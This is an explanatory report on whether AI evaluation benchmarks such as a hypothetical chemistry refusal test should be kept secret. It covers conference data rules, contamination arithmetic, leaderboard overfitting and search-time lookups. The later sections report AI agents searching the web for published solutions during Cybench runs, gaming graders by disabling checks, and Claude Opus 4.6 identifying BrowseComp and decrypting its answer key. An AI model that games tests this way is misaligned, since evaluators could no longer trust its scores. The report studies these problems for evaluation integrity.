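A group with a secret test might hope to publish through the 2026 call, which is newly open to papers that analyse evaluation. These papers need not include code if they introduce no reusable artefact and give enough detail for reviewers to assess their claims. The 2026 call also omits the 2025 call's sentence saying that private datasets cannot count as contributions.

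The organizers did not explain that deletion, which probably has little practical effect because the exemption for analytical papers covers code but not data. Under the reviewing guidelines, reviewers should check that a new dataset is accessible "regardless of the contribution type". If the chemistry group tested 20 models on its 600 secret items and called the paper an analysis, reviewers could still ask for the items, because the analysis would use a new dataset.

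The group could write a paper without any new data. For instance, if it had noticed that its judge model often marks partly helpful answers as refusals, it could test public benchmarks for the same problem and propose a better scoring method. The rules would not require it to publish its own items, since the paper's claims would not depend on them. The work would be useful and could be accepted, but as a paper about scoring, so the group would get little credit for writing 600 items and having two chemists check them.

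The group also could not report the secret test's results and expect reviewers to accept a description of the test as enough. For several categories of paper, reviewers who receive no code must consider whether others can verify the claims independently. Readers cannot check a claim that a named model refused 83% of requests in a test nobody else has, though they can check an argument about scoring methods against public data.

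So the opening helps people who study evaluation, including those who have learnt from building a secret test, but it does little for the secret test itself.

A conference has good reason to be strict about this, because authors could otherwise get credit for a dataset and then share it only with friends or with people who sign an agreement. The organizers name such agreements as a possible misuse of gated access. Reviewers would also find it hard to tell a group that withholds a test to keep future scores valid from one that has exaggerated the quality of its data. The organizers could ask for evidence, such as a record of who holds the items and how outsiders can have a model tested, but their 2026 rules don't offer this option.

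### Other conferences and the competitions track

Some other computing conferences require release earlier than NeurIPS does. The 2026 Joint Conference on Digital Libraries requires a dataset or benchmark to be publicly accessible when authors submit their paper. JCDL's *Call for Resources (Data/Software)* also requires that reviewers can get access without identifying themselves, and asks them to check that links are "free of login or access barriers". A private preview link would not meet these terms. The fully public chemistry test could qualify, and perhaps so could the 400 public items as a separate dataset, but the conference makes no provision for a hidden part.

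ACM Multimedia's *Call for Dataset Papers*, also for 2026, seeks new open datasets and requires a link at submission. Authors must ensure people can use the data legally and freely, at least for academic research. This appears to allow a licence that prohibits commercial use. In principle, the chemistry group could use such a licence to forbid companies to train on its items, but it would also need to permit them to run the test, and it would seldom find out if a company broke the terms. The 2025 *Call for Resource Papers* from CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management, asked for datasets to have a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes them easier to find again.

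These conferences deal mostly with search, libraries and media. Their rules show how widely computer scientists expect to share datasets, but are a poor guide to how a specialist AI safety venue would treat a secret test.

Competition rules can also push organizers to release data, even though many competitions withhold the answers until the end. For its 2026 competitions, NeurIPS required that the data "must be freely available" and encouraged organizers to release it as open data. It is unclear from the call whether this includes the final test items. NeurIPS presumably doesn't expect contestants to receive the answers in advance, since it also asks for fair rules and a plan to deal with leakage in the data.

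A competition could therefore give the chemistry group some credit for a test that stays hidden while the contest runs. The group could provide practice items, run contestants' systems on the 600 secret ones and write a paper about the results. It could publish the paper in a volume of competition papers, which guarantees acceptance after a light review but is worth less to a career than the main proceedings. Or it could submit the paper to the following year's Evaluations and Datasets track. In 2026 that track applied its normal hosting guidelines to papers about competitions, so the group might then have to publish the 600 items.

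### The SafeBench prize

SafeBench, a competition for AI safety benchmarks, offered authors recognition and cash prizes, three of $50,000 and five of $20,000. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, ran it from March 2024 to February 2025 with funding from Schmidt Sciences. By default, entrants had to publish their code and dataset on GitHub. If a submission dealt with a dangerous capability, the organizers would decide case by case whether to release the dataset.

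This gave safety researchers an explicit way to compete without publishing everything. But the papers, code and datasets of all eight winners were public, as the organizers reported when they announced the winners in the Center for AI Safety newsletter *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. Several of the eight tested skills with obvious potential for harm. BioLP-bench tests whether a model can find and correct mistakes in biological laboratory protocols. CVE-Bench tests whether AI agents can exploit 40 critical security flaws in real web applications.

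The outcome does not show that the exception was useless. The organizers received nearly a hundred submissions and did not publish the losing ones as a group, so some of those may have had private data. Perhaps nobody asked for confidentiality, or the judges found public benchmarks easier to assess. Some entries may also have been public before they were submitted, because authors could enter benchmarks they had published after the competition opened.

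The exception also applied only to datasets that might help someone do harm. A test of ordinary honesty contains nothing dangerous, so the stated policy would have required its author to publish it, even though the test can lose its value if models train on it.

### Citations and adoption

A conference paper or a prize rewards authors once, but a benchmark that other people use can bring its authors citations for years, because each paper that reports a score on it will normally cite the paper that introduced it. Publishing the test makes wide use easier. No referee could easily have run private tests for all the thousands of papers that report results on CIFAR-10. A public leaderboard brings the benchmark more attention, since companies promoting a new model also advertise the benchmark it did well on.

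Cybench, one of the three SafeBench first-prize winners, shows how this can work for a safety test. It consists of 40 professional-level hacking exercises in areas such as web security and cryptography. By the time the Center for AI Safety announced the prize, the US and UK government AI safety institutes and the AI company Anthropic had used Cybench to evaluate leading models. That is about as much influence as an academic group's benchmark can have. A private test might have had some of this influence, but its developers would have had to negotiate with each organization and either hand over the exercises or run the tests themselves.

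One successful benchmark cannot show how much of its success came from being public, but researchers in other fields have tried to measure how sharing data affects citations. *Data Reuse and the Open Data Citation Advantage* (Piwowar and Vision, 2013) examined 10,555 papers that measured gene activity. It adjusted for factors such as publication date, the journal's standing and the number of authors, and found that papers with publicly available data received about 9% more citations than similar papers without it (95% confidence interval 5% to 13%).

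A 9% gain would add only four or five citations to a paper that otherwise got 50. The comparison was also observational, so it doesn't prove that sharing the data caused the extra citations. Teams that share their data may also be more careful or better organized than those that don't, and statistical adjustments can't remove every such difference.

The 9% figure is also hard to apply to benchmarks. A biology paper without public data can still report a discovery that others want to cite, but a benchmark paper has much less to offer if others can't use the benchmark, so the penalty for secrecy is probably larger than 9%. On the other hand, a private benchmark could get a good deal of attention if a custodian tested every major model on it. We can't tell from the gene studies how often either happens.

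Citations also don't measure whether a test still works. Researchers who show that models have memorised a benchmark's answers will cite it, and so will companies that report inflated scores on it. If the chemistry group published its items and models learnt them within a year, the benchmark's citation count could keep rising for another five years. A hiring committee that looked only at the count would reward the group even though the benchmark was contaminated.

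### How conferences could credit confidential tests

The smallest change would be to let tests that need it keep reviewer-only access after acceptance. NeurIPS already has much of what this would require, including private preview links and a rule that reviewers keep submissions confidential. It also forbids reviewers in the track to use language models for their reviews. That ban is very important for a secret safety test, because a reviewer who pasted the items into a company's chatbot would be sending them to a developer.

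Under such a rule, the chemistry group could publish a NeurIPS paper on its hidden test once reviewers had read the items. But future readers would have to trust a few reviewers who had looked at the test once, under time pressure, and the 2025 survey suggests that some reviewers might not look at all. The conference would need to assign at least one reviewer to audit the items and publish that reviewer's findings, such as the number of wrong answers in a random sample of 100.

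NeurIPS could also bring back the delay it allowed in 2021. With a one-year delay after the May 2026 deadline, the chemistry group could have used its test privately until May 2027 and then published it. This would require much less trust than permanent secrecy, because readers could eventually check everything. The April 2026 position paper accepts delays of roughly this kind. But a company that wanted to compare its 2028 model with its 2026 model would still need new items, because the test would already be public.

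Third, a conference could accept a deposit in place of public release. The group would give the complete test to an independent custodian, which would check the items and agree to run them on other people's models under published terms. The paper would include a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code computed from their contents, so that if the custodian later released the test, anyone could confirm that the items had not changed. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation already plays a similar role, so a conference would not have to invent one.

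This would give the chemistry group a publication and others a way to use its test. But it would exclude groups that could not find a custodian, unless someone funded enough custodians. The conference would also have to decide what happens if a custodian closes or stops answering requests. It could reasonably require the release of the test items in that case, since researchers could not otherwise use the test.

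A deposit rule would work better if people also counted uses of a test that don't produce citations. A custodian could publish the number of models it had tested each year, and the group that built the test could list that figure in job or grant applications, much as software authors list downloads. Companies might inflate the count by testing many minor versions of a model, so the number of separate organizations whose models were tested would be a better measure.

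The NeurIPS rules for 2026 include none of these changes. The competitions call mentions a 2027 Evaluations and Datasets track as a place to publish papers about this year's contests, so the track seems likely to keep its new name, but the call includes no data rules for it. Until the organizers announce those rules, a group writing a safety test for 2027 should plan to publish most of it.

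## How much does publication inflate later scores?

A group that publishes its test can expect some later scores to be too high, but it is hard to predict by how much. Researchers have measured effects ranging from undetectable to 25 percentage points. Small models trained on a test about a hundred times learnt to reproduce nearly all of it. The effect depends on how many items a model has learnt, how reliably it recalls them and how well it would have scored without learning them. Developers can also overfit to a test by tuning repeatedly against it, even if no model memorises an answer.

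### Five routes to the answers

Angulo and colleagues distinguish five routes of contamination, each defined by the remedy that fails to stop it. The table applies these routes to a genetics test based on one of their examples. The model must identify the gene that causes a patient's illness from the patient's symptoms and some earlier research.

| Route | How it could happen in the genetics test | What would close it |
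|---|---|---|
| Direct | The training data contains the test cases with their answers | Keeping the items private, or removing them from the training data |
| Derivative | The group never published its cases but wrote them from published case reports, which the model has read | Checking where items come from; writing items that combine several sources |
| Temporal | An item asks for a prediction from old evidence, but the model's training data covers the later discovery | Asking about matters that nobody had settled when the training data ended |
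| Distributional | The cases are new but follow a familiar pattern, so the model can guess the gene without weighing the evidence | Changing names, numbers and irrelevant details; generating fresh items |
| Acquired | The model finds the answer while taking the test | Isolating the model and reading the transcripts |

Contamination is direct if hiding the benchmark would have prevented the leak, and derivative otherwise. A translated or reworded test item therefore counts as direct contamination. Angulo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level.

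They claim that a hidden test set closes only the direct route, and they are right that hiding the test set doesn't give complete protection. Even if the genetics group keeps its cases private, the case reports are still in medical journals and the discovery is still in the news. The model can also still exploit a familiar pattern or search the journals during the test.

But hiding the items also weakens two of the other routes. A developer who can read 600 items can write thousands of imitations for training, which is much harder from a one-paragraph description. And a model with web access can't download an answer key that nobody has put online, although it may find the same facts elsewhere. So the claim is better read as a warning that a hidden test still needs other protection than as a reason not to hide one.

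Some routes also matter little for some tests. Background reading doesn't give a model a shortcut on the chemistry test, so the direct and distributional routes are the concern there. If most of the 300 dangerous requests share a style, a model could learn to refuse requests written in that style.

Angulo and colleagues did not measure how much each route adds to scores, but they asked outside readers to check what 38 evaluation documents disclosed. Only 5% of the documents fully reported how the evaluators dealt with direct contamination, and none covered all five routes. The readers often disagreed about whether the acquired route applied to a document at all, so the categories still need clearer rules. Even so, someone reading a published score can seldom tell which routes were open.

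### The arithmetic of leaked items

The earlier formula for a contaminated score used *c*, the share of items a model has memorised, and *p*, its accuracy without memorisation. It assumed that the model always gets a memorised item right, but in reality the model may recall the answer badly or format it wrongly. If it gets memorised items right at a rate *m*, its expected score is

(1 − *c*)*p* + *cm*.

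With *p* = 0.60, *c* = 0.25 and *m* = 0.95, the score is 0.45 + 0.2375, or about 0.69, which is about nine percentage points above the model's true score of 0.60.

The inflation is *c*(*m* − *p*), so it shrinks as the model improves. A model with a true accuracy of 93% would gain only half a point from memorising the same quarter of the test. Memorisation therefore helps weak models most and makes models look more alike. Two models with true accuracies of 60% and 70% that have both memorised a quarter of the items will score about 69% and 76%.

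Unequal contamination can reverse a ranking. A clean model that scores 68% would lose narrowly to the contaminated model whose true accuracy is 60%.

Estimating true accuracy from a score still requires knowing *c*. If *m* is 0.95, a score of 69% could mean a true accuracy of 69% with nothing memorised, or about 43% with half of the test memorised.

If the leaked items are harder than the rest, *p* is lower on those items and the inflation is larger.

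### Planting the answers on purpose

Experimenters can avoid the unknown *c* by contaminating models themselves. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) used the MATH benchmark, whose test set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained small language models (34 million to 344 million parameters) from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set.

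Up to 10 copies of the test made little difference to the share of problems the models solved. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped to the maximum. The same number of copies raised larger models' scores more. But none of the models had learnt to do mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to 0.04% or less, the same as for models that had not been trained on the test.

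A hundred copies of the MATH test is a very large number for models of this size. The researchers trained each model on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest was trained on about 6.9 billion tokens. The test is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies made up roughly 2% of that model's training data. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would need more than 140,000 copies in its training data to reach the same share, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

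It isn't clear whether the test's share of the training data or the number of copies matters more, since larger models memorise more easily. The share evidently matters somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained heavily contaminated models for longer on fresh text, they became worse at predicting the test's solutions. This happened with 32 or more copies for models with 34 million parameters, and with only one copy for models with 93 million. Companies often train models on well over 20 tokens per parameter, so a few copies of a test may have little effect on the final score.

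The researchers also measured, however, how well the models predicted each word of the correct solutions. With one copy of the test in the training data, almost all the models did better than the estimated limit for models trained without the test and with unlimited computing power. That limit is extrapolated from five small model sizes, so the comparison with unlimited computing is shaky. The result does show that a model can absorb part of a test before its score changes.

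Models are also less likely to recite a long answer correctly than a short one. If a model has a 99% chance of producing each token of a memorised solution correctly, it will recite 100 tokens without error about 37% of the time, but 400 tokens only about 2% of the time. Real models don't have a constant error rate, and heavily contaminated ones become more certain as they recite, but longer answers are still harder for them. Schaeffer and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, from 0 to 1. For the largest model with 316 copies, accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. The chemistry test's answers amount to one choice between refusing and helping, so randomness would protect that test much less.

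These results are hard to apply to current models, which are much larger and can actually solve many of the problems. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) took four existing models that could already do some arithmetic and trained each further on the public wording of 100 items from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, using four random seeds. Accuracy on the leaked items rose by an average of 25 points compared with items they had not leaked.

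Accuracy also rose by 19 points on reworded versions that the models had never seen, whereas in the MATH experiment rewording removed the whole gain. One likely reason is that the rewritten problems in the second experiment kept the same numbers and answers, so a model that had learnt the original problem could recognise it and reuse the answer.

Checking for contamination by rewording the questions would have found only the 6-point difference between the original and reworded versions and missed the other 19 points. Opoku and Banahene put the missed share at 76%, with a wide 95% interval of 50% to 113%.

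### A new twin for an old arithmetic test

Writing new problems of the same kind is a stricter check than rewording old ones. In 2024 the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, which OpenAI had published in 2021. Scale AI named the new set GSM1k and kept it private (Zhang, Da and colleagues, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

People wrote 2,108 problems without help from any language model. A second group solved them without seeing the answers, and the team threw out any problem where the two answers differed. After a further quality audit, the team selected 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

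The team checked in several ways that the new problems were not harder than the old ones. People who were shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In timed trials, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set may have been slightly easier.

Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems than on GSM8K. Almost every version of Phi and Mistral tested showed a drop, while leading models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini showed little or none. Memorisation seems to explain part of the drop. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, although the relationship was moderate (squared rank correlation 0.36).

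Leading models may have had good results because their developers filtered the test out of the training data more carefully, or because the models were good enough not to need the memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for only its largest model. The formula also fits this explanation, since memorisation adds almost nothing when *p* is close to *m*.

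A model whose score drops in this way may still have learnt to solve problems it hasn't seen. Phi-2 did 6% worse on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

These results are dated, because the team ran its tests between April and July 2024 and school arithmetic no longer separates leading models. They also don't show what happens on a test that is hard for the best models, where scores have more room to inflate. But the method is still sound, and it depended on keeping the test unpublished. The team promised to release GSM1k in June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%.

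Opoku and Banahene's 2026 audit of five open models appears more reassuring. They compared public and reworded versions of 200 items each from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and found no clear advantage for the public wording. For four of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, they could rule out an advantage much above five points. But they also found, in their planting experiment, that most of the effect of a leak can survive rewording, so similar scores on the two versions don't rule out inflation from a leak.

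Other detection methods have problems too. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, notes that searching for copied text requires the training data, which most companies do not publish, and that methods based on the probability a model assigns to a text often do little better than chance. Braun instead tried to detect contamination from a model's internal activity, but this method found nothing even in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. A negative result from such a detector is therefore poor evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

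### Seen problems and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 software bugs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained that many tests rejected correct solutions and that models had already seen some of the problems.

The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. Of the 82 faulty problems, 49 had tests that demanded details a correct solution did not need, 26 had tests that checked for features the problem description did not mention, and 7 had other faults. One test loaded a function called "get_annotation", a name the description did not specify, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail.

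Faults like this normally lower scores, but they also make memorisation more valuable. A model that has memorised the original fix can supply the name the tests require. On such an item *p* may be close to zero while *m* is high, so nearly every success is suspect. OpenAI first noticed the problem when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not. While working on that task, the model wrote that the setting might have been added around version 4.1 of the software.

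Those 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark. The best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so even a small number of remembered fixes could account for a gain of that size. OpenAI didn't show that remembered fixes caused this gain.

To check for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had each problem and its official solution, and could use up to 15 turns to try to elicit memorized material. All three models reproduced some official fixes or exact details of problem descriptions. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

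GPT-5 had access to the solutions, so its questions could have revealed them. OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the published examples by hand. But it didn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized, or compare scores on those tasks with scores on other tasks of equal difficulty. The audit shows that contamination happened at three companies, but it doesn't measure how many points it added.

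We also can't tell from the audit how much of the contamination came from publishing the benchmark. The benchmark's bugs and fixes were already public in 12 open-source projects, whose code and release notes AI developers commonly use for training. A model that learnt a fix there was contaminated through the derivative route, and keeping the list of 500 tasks private would not have prevented that.

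OpenAI sells models that compete on this benchmark, so it has a stake in how the benchmark is judged. But the research organization Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended moving to SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It later reported that the best scores on that benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Greater ability surely accounts for some of this rise, but the scores alone cannot show how much.

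### Overfitting without seeing an answer

Repeated tuning can spoil a test even if no model learns its items.

Suppose *k* models take a test of *n* items, and nobody used the test to build or choose any of them. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one model's score is more than ε away from its true accuracy is at most 2e^(−2ε²*n*). Adding this up over all the models gives at most 2*k*e^(−2ε²*n*), as Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, set out. If we accept a failure probability of *d* and solve for ε, we find that with probability at least 1 − *d* every score is within

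√(ln(2*k*/*d*) / (2*n*))

of the truth. For a test of 1,000 items and *d* = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 points for one model, 6.4 points for 100 models and 8.0 points for 10,000. Even a million models would widen it only to 9.4. A large test can therefore serve a huge number of models, as long as their makers fixed them in advance.

Real developers look at one score before they decide what to try next. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that this breaks the guarantee, because a model chosen using earlier scores is no longer independent of the test items.

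In an extreme case, someone who knows nothing about a subject can beat chance on a test with a secret answer key by using the scores from repeated submissions. If the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, he could submit 100 sheets of random answers and see how each one scores. Each will score close to 50%, and about half will be slightly above it by luck. He keeps those and reverses every answer on the rest, so nearly all 100 sheets are now slightly better than chance on this test. He then takes a majority vote of the sheets on each question. The combined sheet will score about 60%, or about 69% if he starts with 400 random sheets. On 1,000 new questions, it would still score about 50%.

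With 100 sheets, the combined score is 10 points too high, which exceeds the 6.4-point margin that would apply to models fixed in advance. The trickster learnt about the answer key entirely from the scores, so keeping the answers secret would not have stopped him.

Blum and Hardt showed that on an ordinary leaderboard this kind of error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. They proposed a leaderboard called the Ladder, which shows a team a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. If the margin were five points, the random sheets would almost never produce a new score, and the trickster would learn almost nothing. Under the Ladder, the error grows no faster than the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*, where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of test items, so extra submissions add little error.

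Dwork and colleagues proposed a related method for researchers with their own training data. A program compares a model's results on the training data with its results on the hidden data. If the two agree, the program reports only that they agree; otherwise it returns a deliberately imprecise figure.

Both methods work only if someone holds the test and controls what developers learn from it. Once a group publishes its items and answer key, a developer can privately score as many models as it likes, item by item.

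### Why older benchmarks held up

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether two popular image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, had become useless. They repeated the original procedures for making each benchmark, collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, and ran existing models on them.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" tested existing models on new test sets built to resemble the originals. Every model's accuracy fell, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the loss equalled about five years of progress. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

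Chance cannot explain drops this large, because the margin of error was only about one point. The two main remaining explanations were that researchers had tuned their models to the old images or that the new images were harder. Later models lost less than earlier ones, which is evidence against tuning, because later models had more years of it behind them. On CIFAR-10, each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one, and on ImageNet with about 1.1. On only the easiest new ImageNet images, scores almost exactly matched the old ones.

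This is good evidence that tuning wasn't the main cause, although it can't rule out a little tuning that helped every model equally. It also shows that a lower score on a new test doesn't prove contamination by itself. The drops on ImageNet were larger than any on GSM1k. The case for contamination in GSM1k is convincing mostly because people found the two sets equally hard and the leading models did about equally well on both.

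Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied tuning more directly in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), using 120 contests on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. As in the Netflix contest, teams see their scores on one part of the hidden test (the public part), and their scores on another (the private part) decide the winner. If a team has overfitted to the public part, its score will be higher there than on the private part.

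In most contests, public and private scores agreed closely. Among 34 contests judged by accuracy, only one showed a substantial overall difference, and its organizers confirmed that they had not properly randomized the data split. Two more had large gaps among the top 10% of entries. One of these had a public test of only 90 examples, and the other had drawn all its data from seven people. In the remaining contests, any overfitting typically accounted for less than one percentage point. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of contests, also found that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variation.

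Individual teams can still overfit. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on Higgs boson data with close to 2,000 participants, in which one team openly adjusted its settings to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth.

The results are generally good, probably because most people aren't trying to extract the answer key. They change a model because they think the change will help, and use the score to confirm it. Kaggle also limits how often teams may submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports their scores.

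This evidence should apply reasonably well to language models when a developer keeps the test items out of the training data and uses the score only to choose between versions. Under those conditions, a large test will probably remain reliable through a good deal of reuse, but a small one is more easily compromised. Even for 100 models fixed in advance, with no tuning, the margin on the 600-item chemistry test is 8.3 points.

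This evidence applies poorly to memorisation. Kaggle's contestants never received the test answers, and the image models were trained on images separate from the test set. The web text used to train a language model may include the test questions and answers. Its developer can also write training problems that resemble the test, which people who trained on ImageNet's fixed set of images could not do.

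Rankings also stayed stable because the image models shared training data, so a harder set of images lowered their scores together. Among language models, *c* can be 0.25 for one model and zero for another. GSM1k found differences like this between model families, and nothing in the ImageNet or Kaggle results suggests they would cancel out.

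## What happens when a model can look up the test while taking it?

A model with web access can find a test's answers even if its developer kept the test out of the training data. Estimates of how often this happens range from 0.3% of runs on one hacking benchmark to over a third of successful runs in a later study of the same benchmark. The effect on total scores seems to have been smaller, from a quarter of a point to perhaps six points, because models could often have solved the problems anyway.

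Suppose a company finished collecting training data in January and the chemistry group posted its 600 items in June. The company's model cannot have memorised the answers. But if an evaluator gives it a search tool in July, the model can search for the wording of item 212 and find a page with the answer.

The earlier formula for inflation, *c*(*m* − *p*), still applies, with *c* now the share of items whose answers the model finds during the run. This share can be zero in one run and large in the next, depending on what the evaluator lets the model access, whereas the share of memorised items is fixed once training ends.

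### Two counts on the same hacking test

In late 2025 CAISI used language models to search its old evaluation logs for runs in which a model had got round the intended task. Hamin and Edelman, who introduced the results, call it solution contamination when a model "accesses information that improperly reveals the solution to an evaluation task". They distinguish this from grader gaming, where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring, for example by disabling a check in the code so that the tests pass.

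On Cybench, the set of 40 hacking exercises, at least 0.3% of the logs contained a success that came from looking up the solution. On SWE-bench Verified the figure was 0.1%. These percentages rest on very few cases, since CAISI found three such successes by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by its o3 on Cybench, and two by o3 on SWE-bench Verified. People checked every case, so the reported lookups are probably real, but the search tool may have missed others. Failed attempts at shortcuts of all kinds were much more common. For example, all 14 models in one analysis tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer from clues in the wording, and none succeeded.

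A model does not always need the web to find an answer. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution in a configuration file, where somebody had accidentally left it.

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) reported a far higher rate in *Every Model Cheats*. They gave 22 models web search tools and ran each model once on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench exercises. Of the 210 passes, 78 (37.1%) involved what they counted as cheating, mostly web searches for published solutions. That is about 15% of all runs, which is the fairer comparison with CAISI's 0.3%.

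Differences in method explain some of the gap. CAISI's agents reached the web through general coding tools, whereas Kouremetis and colleagues tested newer models and gave them dedicated search tools. They also flagged a pass if the agent had searched for the name of the exercise or the competition it came from, even if nobody could confirm that the agent had copied a solution.

They then repeated the runs with an instruction not to search for the solution or read it from the test's own files. The share of passes that involved cheating fell to 14.7%, and a sterner warning reduced it to 5.9%. The total number of passes hardly changed under the milder instruction, going from 205 to 204 across the 21 models with valid runs in both conditions. GPT-5.4, for instance, passed 10 exercises without the instruction, only 2 of them without cheating, and 11 with it, 9 of them without cheating.

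Kouremetis and colleagues subtract every flagged pass, which lowers the average score from 41.5% to 26.1%. But looking up a problem doesn't raise a model's score if the model could have solved it anyway. With the milder instruction, the 21 models solved 36% of the exercises cleanly, compared with an overall pass rate of 42% without that instruction. Lookups therefore probably inflated the average score by closer to six points than fifteen. Results for individual models are less certain because each model had only one attempt per exercise, and chance could easily shift its total by four exercises.

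### Medical questions and deep research agents

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested search agents on three public question sets. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the dataset with its answers on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts many benchmarks. After the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole test was only about half a point. But the paper notes that one point can change the ranking on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

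Search agents have since become more thorough. A deep research agent searches the web repeatedly, reads the pages it finds and combines them into an answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one such agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six sets of medical questions. The study recorded when a search result pointed to a site likely to host benchmark material, and when a page contained the question alone or with its answer.

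On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent opened a page with the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. It got about 95% of those right and about 85% of the rest. If the leaked questions were otherwise as hard as the rest, the leaks accounted for about 2.4 points of its 87.3% total score. Pages that contained only the question did not reliably help.

The largest score inflation Wang and colleagues report is 4%, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which no suspicious site appeared in the search results (20.8%). But they detected an answer leak for only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most two percentage points. Unless they missed some leaks, the rest of the gap probably has another cause, such as a difference in difficulty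 between the two sets of questions.

They also gave Google's Gemini Deep Research 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. The agent visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of them. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without it, so the leaks could have raised its score only slightly.

### BrowseComp

BrowseComp has 1,266 problems that test whether a model can find obscure information on the web, so an evaluator cannot turn off web access during the test. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected its published results for Claude Opus 4.6 after a better detection method found answers that relied on leaked benchmark material.

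Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) corrects two scores for such answers. When several copies of the model worked together, the company found 11. It blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still got 8 right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the best set-up with a single copy, Anthropic found three more and marked them wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

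The choice between these methods can affect a score more than it did here. If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong in the first set-up, the score would have fallen by 0.87 points instead of 0.24. Marking a looked-up answer wrong assumes that the model could not have found it legitimately. Rerunning the problem tests that assumption, but a single problem can take hundreds of searches.

In two of the 11 cases, the model had first worked out that it was taking a test and which test it was. BrowseComp had published its answer key in an obscured form, but the key did not stay secret. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, the model tried the same approach on 16 other problems and failed. In four cases it searched for the benchmark instead of researching the question and gave no usable answer, so looking for the answer key can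 lower a score as well as raise it.

Anthropic did not treat this as a safety failure, because nobody had told the model to avoid such material. Still, a quarter-point score correction is weak evidence of what would happen on a test where the model had fewer legitimate ways to succeed.

### Why the low rates are uncertain

Evaluators usually learn about lookups from transcripts, so any estimate of how often they happen depends on having the transcripts and reading them well. Anthropic's original method missed cases on BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam that its improved method later found. When Wang and colleagues compared their detector with human annotations on one small dataset, everything it flagged as an answer leak was real, but it missed about one leak in six.

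Commercial research agents often show users only a summary and a list of links. An outside tester can open the links to check whether they contain the test answers, but can't see the agent's searches or tell when it settled on its answer. Companies' public reports don't always provide this information. Kouremetis and colleagues examined reports from the seven companies whose models they tested. Four companies described tests of hacking skills, and none of the four reported auditing the results for cheating.

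The trend is also hard to predict. The only models CAISI caught successfully looking up Cybench answers were among the newest and most capable it had tested, which might suggest that the problem will grow as models become more capable. But Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relationship between a model's skill and how often it tried to cheat.

### Remedies and what they cost

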